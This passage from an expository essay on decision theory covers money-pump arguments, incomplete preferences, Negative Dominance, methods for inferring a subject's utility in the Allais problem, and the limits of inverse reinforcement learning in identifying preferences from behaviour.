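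Someone who really prefers A to B and D to C should prefer them by some margin, so suppose that losing $10 wouldn't change her mind. She takes A minus $10 on heads and D minus $10 on tails. Before the coin toss, this gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus $10 in every case. If she had planned to take B on heads and C on tails, she would have had the same chances without losing the $10.

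Few people would defend preferring a lottery minus $10 to the lottery itself. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts an even stronger dominance principle. The more controversial assumption is that a rational agent never follows a plan if she prefers another available plan, either before or after the toss. A resolute agent can reject this assumption and carry out her plan to take B and C, even though she would rather have A once the coin lands heads.

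Incomplete preferences don't force anyone into this loss, since an undecided agent is free to take B and C. But Levi's Mr. Unsurething chooses by security, comparing the worst payoffs, so he still takes A and D even if A pays $10 less and D's $5 million prize is $10 smaller. Overall, he then has a 55% chance of getting $10 less than B and C would have given him, and otherwise gets the same. He prefers the plan of taking B and C but doesn't follow it unless he commits to it before the toss.

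His preferences would have let him choose B and C, so the problem is the rule that Levi used to explain the Allais choices. Anyone who reliably makes those choices, even when they cost a little more, can lose in this way, whether or not the choices express preferences.

Gustafsson assumes completeness when he extends his argument to the full independence axiom. He concedes that such arguments don't seem able to show that rationality requires completeness. Someone could therefore accept his case against the Allais preferences without accepting completeness.

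### Exploiting an undecided agent

Gustafsson (2022) argues for completeness directly in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose someone has a week in Rome booked and can't rank it against a week in Oslo. She prefers Rome to Rome minus $10, but she can't rank Rome minus $10 against Oslo either. She knows in advance that someone will offer to swap Rome for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome minus $10. Neither swap gives her something she likes less than what she gives up, so it seems permissible for her to accept both. If she does, she ends up with the holiday she started with and $10 less.

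But nothing forces her to accept either offer. If she keeps Oslo, the other person has swapped one holiday for another and made no money. Someone with circular preferences can be in a worse position, because following her preferences requires her to pay in some sequences of offers.

The book responds that it is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free, and that a sequence of choices can be irrational only if at least one of the choices is irrational or the preferences behind them are. Her preferences don't rule out either swap, so the fault would lie with the preferences.

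She can block this exploitation by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up Rome for Oslo, she would refuse Rome minus $10. Following this rule doesn't require her to rank Rome against Oslo. She could also keep what she has unless she prefers the alternative, which would prevent even the first swap.

Both rules make her choice depend on the past. Suppose two people with the same preferences both hold a week in Oslo and can swap it for Rome minus $10. One gave up Rome to get Oslo, and the other started with Oslo. Under the first rule, only the second person may swap, although their options from now on are identical. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this difference by assuming that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach.

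McClennen's resolute agent breaks the same principle, so this objection applies to both positions. But the undecided agent gives up less. She relies on the past only when her preferences don't settle the choice, and she doesn't have to take an option she likes less than another. The resolute agent has to take Y when she could have a certain million that she would otherwise prefer. If the past may ever matter, it seems more reasonable to rely on it when preferences don't settle a choice than to go against a preference because of it.

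This defence works less well for someone who always picks by security. Return to the agent who ranks P above Q, and chooses Q over R and R over P for security. She holds P and knows that three offers are coming:

- First, she can pay $1 to keep P and end the offers.
- If she declines, she can swap P for Q.
- If she declines again, she can swap P for R.

At the last offer, she would take R. Knowing this, she would treat the second offer as a choice between Q and R, and take Q. The first offer is then a choice between P minus $1 and Q. She prefers P minus $1 to Q, so she pays. If she had declined all three offers, she would have kept P for free.

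*Money-Pump Arguments* uses this sequence against people with circular preferences. The agent here doesn't have circular preferences, but her two-stage rule makes her choices circular in the same way. She could avoid this by giving up the rule or by not letting it lead her back to options she has already turned down. Either change would make her choices harder to predict from the options in front of her.

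### Negative Dominance

Agents with incomplete preferences can also face problems in a single choice. The usual theories of incomplete preferences keep independence, and Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that this leads to a surprising kind of preference when the outcomes themselves are unranked.

His example is someone with some apples and oranges. (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges, and (0, 0) means no change. She prefers having more of both fruits, but she hasn't ranked (4, −2) or (−2, 4) against no change. A lottery gives her an even chance of each. On average, she gains one apple and one orange, which she prefers to no change. If each of her permissible utility functions gives a fixed positive value to each apple and each orange, the lottery is better than no change under every function, so she prefers it.

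However, she doesn't prefer either possible result to what she has now. Lederman thinks she therefore shouldn't prefer the lottery, since she will get one of the results and not their average. Under his general principle, Negative Dominance, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second.

One might blame the averaging rather than independence. Lederman shows that averaging one fruit at a time is enough to cause the conflict. Suppose that when a lottery changes only her number of apples, or only her number of oranges, she values it at its average. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is then as good as no change, and the same goes for oranges. Independence does the rest:

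| Four equally likely outcomes | Compared with no change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | Equally good | It mixes two lotteries that are each as good as no change |
| (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | Better | Two outcomes have improved by four pieces of fruit |
| (4, −2), (4, −2), (−2, 4), (−2, 4) | Better | Averaging the pairs that differ in one fruit leaves the value unchanged |

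For example, (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in oranges, so an even chance of the two is as good as (4, −2). The last row is the original lottery. Independence requires her to prefer it to no change, but Negative Dominance forbids this.

This can happen even if she would accept some trades between the two fruits, such as giving up two oranges for ten apples. The proof assumes only that four apples aren't enough to determine her preference, and likewise with the fruits reversed. Lederman also proves versions in which she is risk-averse or values each extra apple less than the one before.

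She has some reason to prefer the lottery. If she could play it a hundred times, she would have about a 99.9% chance of ending up with more of both fruits. But she prefers most of the possible results of a hundred plays to no change, so a defender of Negative Dominance can accept the hundred plays and still reject a single play.

A better objection to Negative Dominance is that very similar reasoning fails elsewhere. Suppose one option gives her Rome plus $10 if a coin lands heads and Oslo plus $10 if it lands tails, while a second gives her Oslo on heads and Rome on tails. However the coin lands, she doesn't prefer the first option's result to the second's. Yet the first option offers the same chance of each holiday, with $10 added, so she should surely prefer it. The philosopher Caspar Hare drew attention to such conflicts in 2010. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the first option,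 because she prefers Rome plus $10 to Rome. But if it can be right to prefer an option even though she wouldn't prefer its result however the coin landed, Negative Dominance loses some of its intuitive appeal.

Lederman explores keeping Negative Dominance and restricting independence instead. In his theory, independence applies only when the agent can compare all the outcomes with one another. He proves that this is consistent with always preferring a stochastically dominant lottery, but he hasn't found a simple formula for the resulting preferences. His theory also doesn't vindicate the Allais choices. Its violations of independence come from mixing gains and losses of different goods, and he doesn't see how a concern for security could explain them.

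The conflict doesn't arise in the Allais problem itself, where everyone can rank the prizes and is undecided only about lotteries over them. In such cases, Negative Dominance is just ordinary dominance, and any set of utility functions that rise with money satisfies it. Mr. Unsurething can therefore keep independence without violating Negative Dominance.

Neither Sartre's young man nor someone choosing between Rome and Oslo can rank the outcomes themselves. If preferences are incomplete in enough cases of this kind, an agent who keeps independence may have to prefer a lottery even though she prefers none of its outcomes to what she already has. To defend incomplete preferences as a general account of rational choice, Levi and Seidenfeld would then have to accept this drawback of keeping independence.

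## Inferring a utility function under each explanation

Analysts infer people's utilities to predict their choices and advise them on decisions. When someone's choices violate expected utility, the inferred utilities depend on how the analyst explains the violation, and can differ enough to reverse the advice.

### One subject, four analyses

Suppose a subject makes the usual forced choices in the Allais problem, A over B and D over C. She then fills in a table of 24 rows, each offering $1 million for sure or a chance of $5 million. The chance rises from 77% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. She is sure that she prefers the $1 million when the chance is 80% or less, and the gamble when it is 97% or more. She marks the 16 rows in between "unsure".

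She then goes through the table again and must choose in every row. Her sure answers stay the same. Where she was unsure, she takes the $1 million at odd percentages and the gamble at even ones, as someone picking arbitrarily might. On the usual scale, winning nothing has utility 0, $5 million has utility 1 and $1 million has utility v, so each gamble's expected utility is its chance of winning.

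An analyst who blames noise assumes that v is a single number and that the subject makes the logistic errors described earlier, with sensitivity s. The values that make all the subject's forced choices most probable are v = 0.885, with a standard error of 0.026, and s of about 19. The two Allais choices hardly affect this estimate. At v = 0.885, B is better than A by only 0.003, so the model predicts that the subject chooses A 49% of the time and both A and D about a quarter of the time.

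The estimate depends on her arbitrary picks. The same method would have put v at about 0.965 if she had taken the $1 million whenever she was unsure, and at about 0.805 if she had taken the gamble instead. In either case she would have switched only once, so she would have looked very precise.

An analyst who thinks she has rank-dependent preferences needs a weighting function. With the one given earlier and σ = 0.61, the median that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the weights are w(0.10) = 0.186, w(0.11) = 0.195 and w(0.99) = 0.912. Preferring A to B requires

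v > 0.186 + (0.912 − 0.186)v, so v > 0.186/0.274, or about 0.68.

Preferring D to C requires

0.186 > 0.195v, so v < 0.186/0.195, or about 0.95.

The Allais choices therefore fit any v between 0.68 and 0.95. The answers she was sure of in the table also require v to be between w(0.80) = 0.61 and w(0.97) = 0.84, which narrows the range to 0.68–0.84. To explain why she was unsure in 16 rows, the analyst would have to add noise or indecision to this analysis.

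If she made a mistake, the analyst has to ask her which choice she retracts. Suppose she retracts D, as Savage did. Her choice of A then puts v above 10/11, whether the analyst drops D or replaces it with C, and the answers she was sure of put v below 0.97. If she retracts A instead, v is between 0.80 and 10/11. She can also check the result. A value above 10/11 implies that she prefers the $1 million in every row up to 90%, including ten rows where she had been unsure. If she is still unsure about those rows, she probably never had a firm preference for A.

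An analyst who thinks her preferences are incomplete keeps only the sure answers and reports that v is between 0.80 and 0.97. The difference in expected utility between A and B, 0.11v − 0.10, then runs from −0.012 to 0.007, as does the difference between C and D, so neither pair is ranked. Her unsure answers indicate that she hasn't ruled out values as low as 0.81 or as high as 0.96, so the range isn't wide merely because the analyst asked too few questions.

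| Explanation | Answers used | Utility of $1 million | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | All forced choices | 0.885, standard error 0.026 | B, barely | D, barely |
| Rank-dependent preferences | Allais choices and sure answers | 0.68 to 0.84 | A | D |
| Mistake, if she disowns D | Choice of A and sure answers | 0.91 to 0.97 | A | C |
| Incomplete preferences | Sure answers | 0.80 to 0.97 | Unranked | Unranked |

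The standard error and the range in the last row measure different things. Asking her four times as many questions would roughly halve the standard error, but the range would stay the same as long as she remained unsure.

Suppose she wants advice on whether to take $1 million or an 85% chance of $5 million. The noise analysis favours the $1 million, and so does the mistake analysis if she disowned D. The incomplete-preferences analysis doesn't determine which she should take.

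The rank-dependent analysis supports both answers. Under her own weighting, an 85% chance counts as 0.65, which is less than the lowest possible v, so she prefers the $1 million. An analyst who considers the weighting a bias would instead compare the same v with the true probability of 0.85 and recommend the gamble, since v is at most 0.84. Which answer is right depends on whether she would want her weighting of probabilities to count, since both use the same utility function.

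### The trade-off method

In the table, the subject states what chance of the best prize is as good to her as a sure thing. If she distorts probabilities, her answers also distort the inferred utility. Wakker and Deneffe proposed the trade-off method to avoid this problem in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996).

In one of their experiments, subjects imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. The common operation gave them 5 more years of life if they had the first disease and 6 if they had the second. The new operation gave them 2 years with the first disease and Y years with the second. Each subject named the value of Y, labeled x₁, that made the operations equally good. Subjects then answered the same question with x₁ in place of the 6 years, giving a new value x₂, and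 so on up to x₄.

Write q for the weight a subject gives to having the second disease. Her first two answers imply

q[u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − q)[u(5) − u(2)]

q[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − q)[u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so going from 6 years to x₁ adds as much utility as going from x₁ to x₂. The analyst doesn't need to know q, which can be a distorted probability or the patient's private guess about an event with no stated odds, as long as the patient uses the same q throughout. The method therefore also works under rank-dependent utility, provided the outcomes keep the same order. They do here, because the second disease always leaves her with more years than the first.

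For the 41 subjects in the main analysis, the four answers averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Starting from 6 years, the steps grow from 5.3 years to 8.4, so each extra year added less utility than the one before. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and x₄ a utility of 1, the three answers between them have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

Wakker and Deneffe then asked 20 of these people the more familiar question: what chance of living x₄ years, and otherwise 6, would be as good as living x₁ years for sure? Under expected utility, the answer should be 25%, but the average was 53.5%. For x₂ and x₃, the averages were 69.8% and 87.5%, instead of the predicted 50% and 75%. In a similar experiment with money, the averages were closer to the predictions but still too high, at 35.8%, 56.3% and 79.3%.

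Our subject's table has the same format, so her 0.885 may be too high for the same reason. A trade-off ladder could check this. The analyst could ask what prize x₁ would make a 20% chance of x₁ and an 80% chance of $6 million as good as a 20% chance of nothing and an 80% chance of $7 million. Asking again with x₁ in place of nothing gives the next rung, and so on up to $5 million. Every rung stays below $6 million, so the order of the outcomes doesn't change. The ladder supports the noise analysis if $1 million comes nearly nine-tenths of the way up, counting rungs, and rank-dependent preferences if it comes about seven-tenths of the way up, since w(0.885) is 0.69.

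Errors accumulate in the ladder because each question uses the previous answer, as the online guide *Wakker & Deneffe (1996) Tradeoff Method Help* warns. The life-duration questions were also hypothetical. Wakker and Deneffe discarded nine of the original 54 subjects, mostly for preferring fewer years to more or leaving questions blank, and four others for whom no lifespan was long enough to serve as x₄.

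An undecided subject is a harder case, because she has no single answer to give. If any x₁ from 10 to 13 years seems acceptable, she picks one, and every later rung depends on that pick. The analyst can check for this by building the ladder again with different fixed outcomes, such as 4 years and 1 year instead of 5 and 2, and adjusting the first step to match. The later rungs should then come out the same. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues) later extended the method to measure loss aversion as well.

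### Correcting for known biases

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, propose correcting the utilities for typical amounts of probability weighting and loss aversion when the analyst has only ordinary answers and can't question the subject again. They regard expected utility as the right theory for giving advice but a poor description of how people answer questions.

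Their correction for the format in our subject's table assumes that she takes the sure $1 million as her starting point. Winning $5 million is then a gain, and getting nothing is a loss, which she feels more strongly. If she finds a chance p of $5 million as good as the $1 million, the corrected utility is

v = w₊(p)/[w₊(p) + 2.25 × w₋(1 − p)].

Here w₊ and w₋ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and 2.25 is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates are 0.61 for w₊ and 0.69 for w₋. With these numbers, an answer of 88.5% gives a corrected v of 0.62, and the unsure range of 0.80 to 0.97 becomes 0.51 to 0.82.

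The correction is large, so the inferred utilities depend heavily on whether the numbers used in it suit the person. In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancies between utilities based on probabilities and utilities based on certainty equivalents. It did less well in a harder test by Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, which measured how 65 economics students in Murcia valued two states of poor health. The study used five methods and three lengths of life, giving 60 comparisons between methods.

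| How the researchers calculated the utilities | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, each year of life counting equally | 44 of 60 |
| Prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's medians | 33 of 60 |
| Prospect theory with the medians of these students' own estimates | 15 of 60 |

Medians estimated from this group worked much better than borrowed ones, though part of the improvement is automatic because the researchers estimated these medians from the same answers they were comparing. The students also varied widely. The middle half of their loss-aversion estimates spanned about 1.5 on average, so a value of 2.25 would have been badly wrong for many students.

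Correcting for probability weighting can even make inferred utilities less consistent. In Bleichrodt's *Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk* (2001), one-stage gambles and equivalent two-stage gambles gave different utilities, and correcting for the usual kind of probability weighting widened the gap. Even so, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) observe in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that much of the literature estimates only some of the theory's parameters or takes them from earlier studies. Medians borrowed from those studies may be good enough for an average over many people, but they're a weak basis for telling one person that she undervalues a gamble.

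### Describing a set of utilities

If the subject is undecided, the analyst needs a way to describe every utility function she hasn't ruled out. Linear constraints do this. Suppose there are n outcomes with unknown utilities u₁ to uₙ, and she surely prefers lottery p to lottery q. Then

(p₁ − q₁)u₁ + … + (pₙ − qₙ)uₙ > 0.

Each sure answer adds one such inequality, and the set contains all the utilities that satisfy every inequality. To check whether her answers settle a new comparison, the analyst calculates the smallest and largest possible values of the same sum for the new pair. Standard linear programming software can calculate both quickly, even with many outcomes. If both are positive, the first lottery has higher expected utility under every function in the set. If one is positive and the other negative, her answers don't settle the comparison. If no utilities satisfy all the inequalities,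 either at least one supposedly sure answer was wrong or her preferences don't fit expected utility.

Reporting a separate utility range for each outcome isn't enough, because it leaves out how the utilities are related. Suppose the subject is also sure that she prefers $1 million to a 90% chance of $2 million, so v > 0.9t, where t is the utility of $2 million. Halving both sides gives 0.5v > 0.45t, so a 50% chance of $1 million has a higher expected utility than a 45% chance of $2 million. The separate ranges don't show this, because they put the first gamble's expected utility between 0.40 and 0.485 and the second's between 0.36 and 0.45, and these overlap.

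A set can also be wide because the analyst has asked few questions. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that call one option "necessarily" preferred to another if every model that fits the person's answers so far ranks it higher. These methods would leave most pairs open for someone who has a complete ranking but has answered only two questions. The analyst can tell the two cases apart by asking about the open pairs. A person with a complete ranking will say which option she prefers, while an undecided person will say again that she is unsure.

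Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure how undecided someone is about a lottery by the width of the range of sure amounts she can't rank against it. For small risks around a given average payoff, this width is proportional to the difference in risk aversion between the most and least risk-averse utility functions in her set. The width also depends on how risky the lottery is, so it means little unless the analyst specifies the lottery.

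### Deciding with a set

A subject whose v is between 0.80 and 0.97 faces the earlier choice between $1 million and an 85% chance of $5 million. An option's regret under a given utility function is how far it falls short of the best available option.

| Option | Utility if v = 0.80 | Utility if v = 0.97 | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for sure | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
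| 85% chance of $5 million | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

Under unanimity, the adviser recommends an option only if every utility function favours it. The functions at the two ends of the range favour different options, so the adviser recommends neither and leaves the decision to her. Under the best-worst-case rule, the adviser compares each option's lowest utility and chooses the gamble. Under the minimax-regret rule, the adviser chooses the $1 million because its maximum regret is 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the gamble.

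As with Levi's Mr. Unsurething, which option has the best worst case depends on the utility scale. If the analyst instead fixes the utility of $1 million at 1, the gamble's lowest expected utility is 0.88, so the same rule picks the $1 million.

The regret rule's advice can also depend on the scale. With an 88% chance of $5 million, it recommends the $1 million on the first scale and the gamble on the second. At 85%, it recommends the $1 million on both. An adviser who uses either rule should check whether the recommendation stays the same when the scale changes, or compare sure amounts of money, as cautious expected utility does. Unanimity avoids this problem because changing the scale never changes which option a utility function ranks higher, but it often gives no advice.

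### Why choices can't identify the theory of error

The four analyses use the same answers and differ in how they connect what the subject wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no record of her choices, however large, can reveal the right connection.

They work in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. In their set-up, a person has a reward function, which plays the role of utility, and a "planner", which is any rule for turning a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and errors. The analyst already knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

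Any reward function is compatible with the subject's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. In the Allais case, no choice she makes could refute the claim that v is really 0.3 and that she always overvalues $1 million when she can have it for certain.

A natural reply is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account, and they identify three absurd accounts that are about as simple as any can be:

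- She wants nothing in particular, and just behaves as she does.
- Whatever she does is exactly what she wants.
- She wants the opposite of whatever she does, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few more lines of code. A realistic account must also include how strong each of her biases is and when it applies, which probably makes it longer. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a realistic account produces another account of the same behaviour, almost equal in length, in which she wants the opposite.

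The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. One is that people's judgments about rationality vary too much to infer from behaviour with a simple rule. The evidence for this includes Slovic and Tversky's experiment on the Allais problem, in which people disagreed about which answers were rational. The results about the absurd accounts are proved, assuming a reasonable programming language.

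Analysts rule out the theory that our subject hates money by using what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that she prefers more money to less. Another is that she is right when she says she is sure, and the analysis that treats her preferences as incomplete depends on it. These assumptions are reasonable, but they didn't come from her choices, so the analyst should state them.

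### Work since then and data that help

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that researchers can improve on a crude theory of error by adding known biases by hand or by trying to learn the theory from data. Skalse and Abate (2024) take another approach in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, working out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward is faulty.

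Even a correct theory of error leaves the reward function partly undetermined when choices unfold over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines a reward function only up to a certain kind of transformation. For example, an analyst could add a bonus for entering a room and an equal penalty for leaving it, adjusted for delay, without changing the person's best course of action. Extra restrictions remove this ambiguity. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers sometimes take a player's goal as known, such as winning a game, and infer her beliefs. In other cases they assume that her beliefs match the true probabilities, which makes it easier to infer what she wants.

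Researchers can also infer a range instead of a single answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds that cover every behaviour the data allow. The four-row table above similarly shows, on a small scale, how much v changes from one explanation to the next.

New kinds of data help more than larger amounts of the same kind. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records of a person's behaviour, but the person would want a different action in each. A procedure that uses only the records behaves identically in both, so its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 100%, and it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Longer records don't change this, but reliable statements from the person can, and so can experiments that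 would turn out differently in the two worlds.

Our subject's trade-off ladder is such an experiment, and her "unsure" answers and disowned choices are such statements. An analyst still needs to decide what "unsure" means. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could flip a coin instead.

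| Treatment of the coin-flip answers | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced group, no coin flips allowed | 83% |
| Second group, coin flips left out | 89% |
| Second group, coin flips counted as half a vote each | 77% |

Neither treatment reproduced the forced answers, and both differences were statistically significant. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. An analyst who codes "unsure" as missing or as an even split can therefore get the wrong utilities. The researchers propose treating indecision as a third answer with its own score. In one version, the person has a single utility function and tends to answer "unsure" when two options differ in utility by less than some threshold.

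This threshold model could fit our subject's table as well as a set of utilities does, with v at 0.885 and a threshold of about 0.085. Asking her to choose between an 85% and a 90% chance of $5 million would help distinguish the two. These options differ by only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the threshold model predicts that she will usually be unsure which is better. Every function in a set of utilities ranks the 90% chance higher, so if such a set describes her preferences, she should choose it without hesitation.

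Letting people select several options or put off choosing also helps. In the gift-card experiment, Gerasimou recovered a single best-fitting ranking for 86% of the people whose choices matched one of his models. He uses a vote on whether to plant trees or build a playground to show how single choices can hide indifference. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each may name only one option, Basel and Cora might both name the playground, which then wins although nobody prefers it.

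### What to report with an inferred utility

A utility function is hard to interpret without the following details, whether it describes a person or a language model:

- The questions, the answers the subject could give, and how the answers affected payment. Readers need to know if she could say that she was unsure or indifferent.
- The outcomes that define 0 and 1 on the scale.
- The assumed link between utilities and choices, including any weighting function, loss aversion or error model, and whether the numbers in it came from this subject or from earlier studies.
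- How many answers the analyst dropped, revised or counted as ties, and who decided that they were mistakes.
- The standard error, if the analyst assumed a single utility function, and separately the range that the sure answers allow. With several outcomes, the inequalities should be listed as well.
- The result under at least one other explanation of the same choices.
- How well the utilities predict answers that the analyst left out of the fitting, preferably in a different format.
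- For any recommendation, the rule used when permissible functions disagree, and the point at which the advice would change. For our subject, the smallest-regret rule switches from the $1 million to the gamble at a chance of 88.5% on the original scale.
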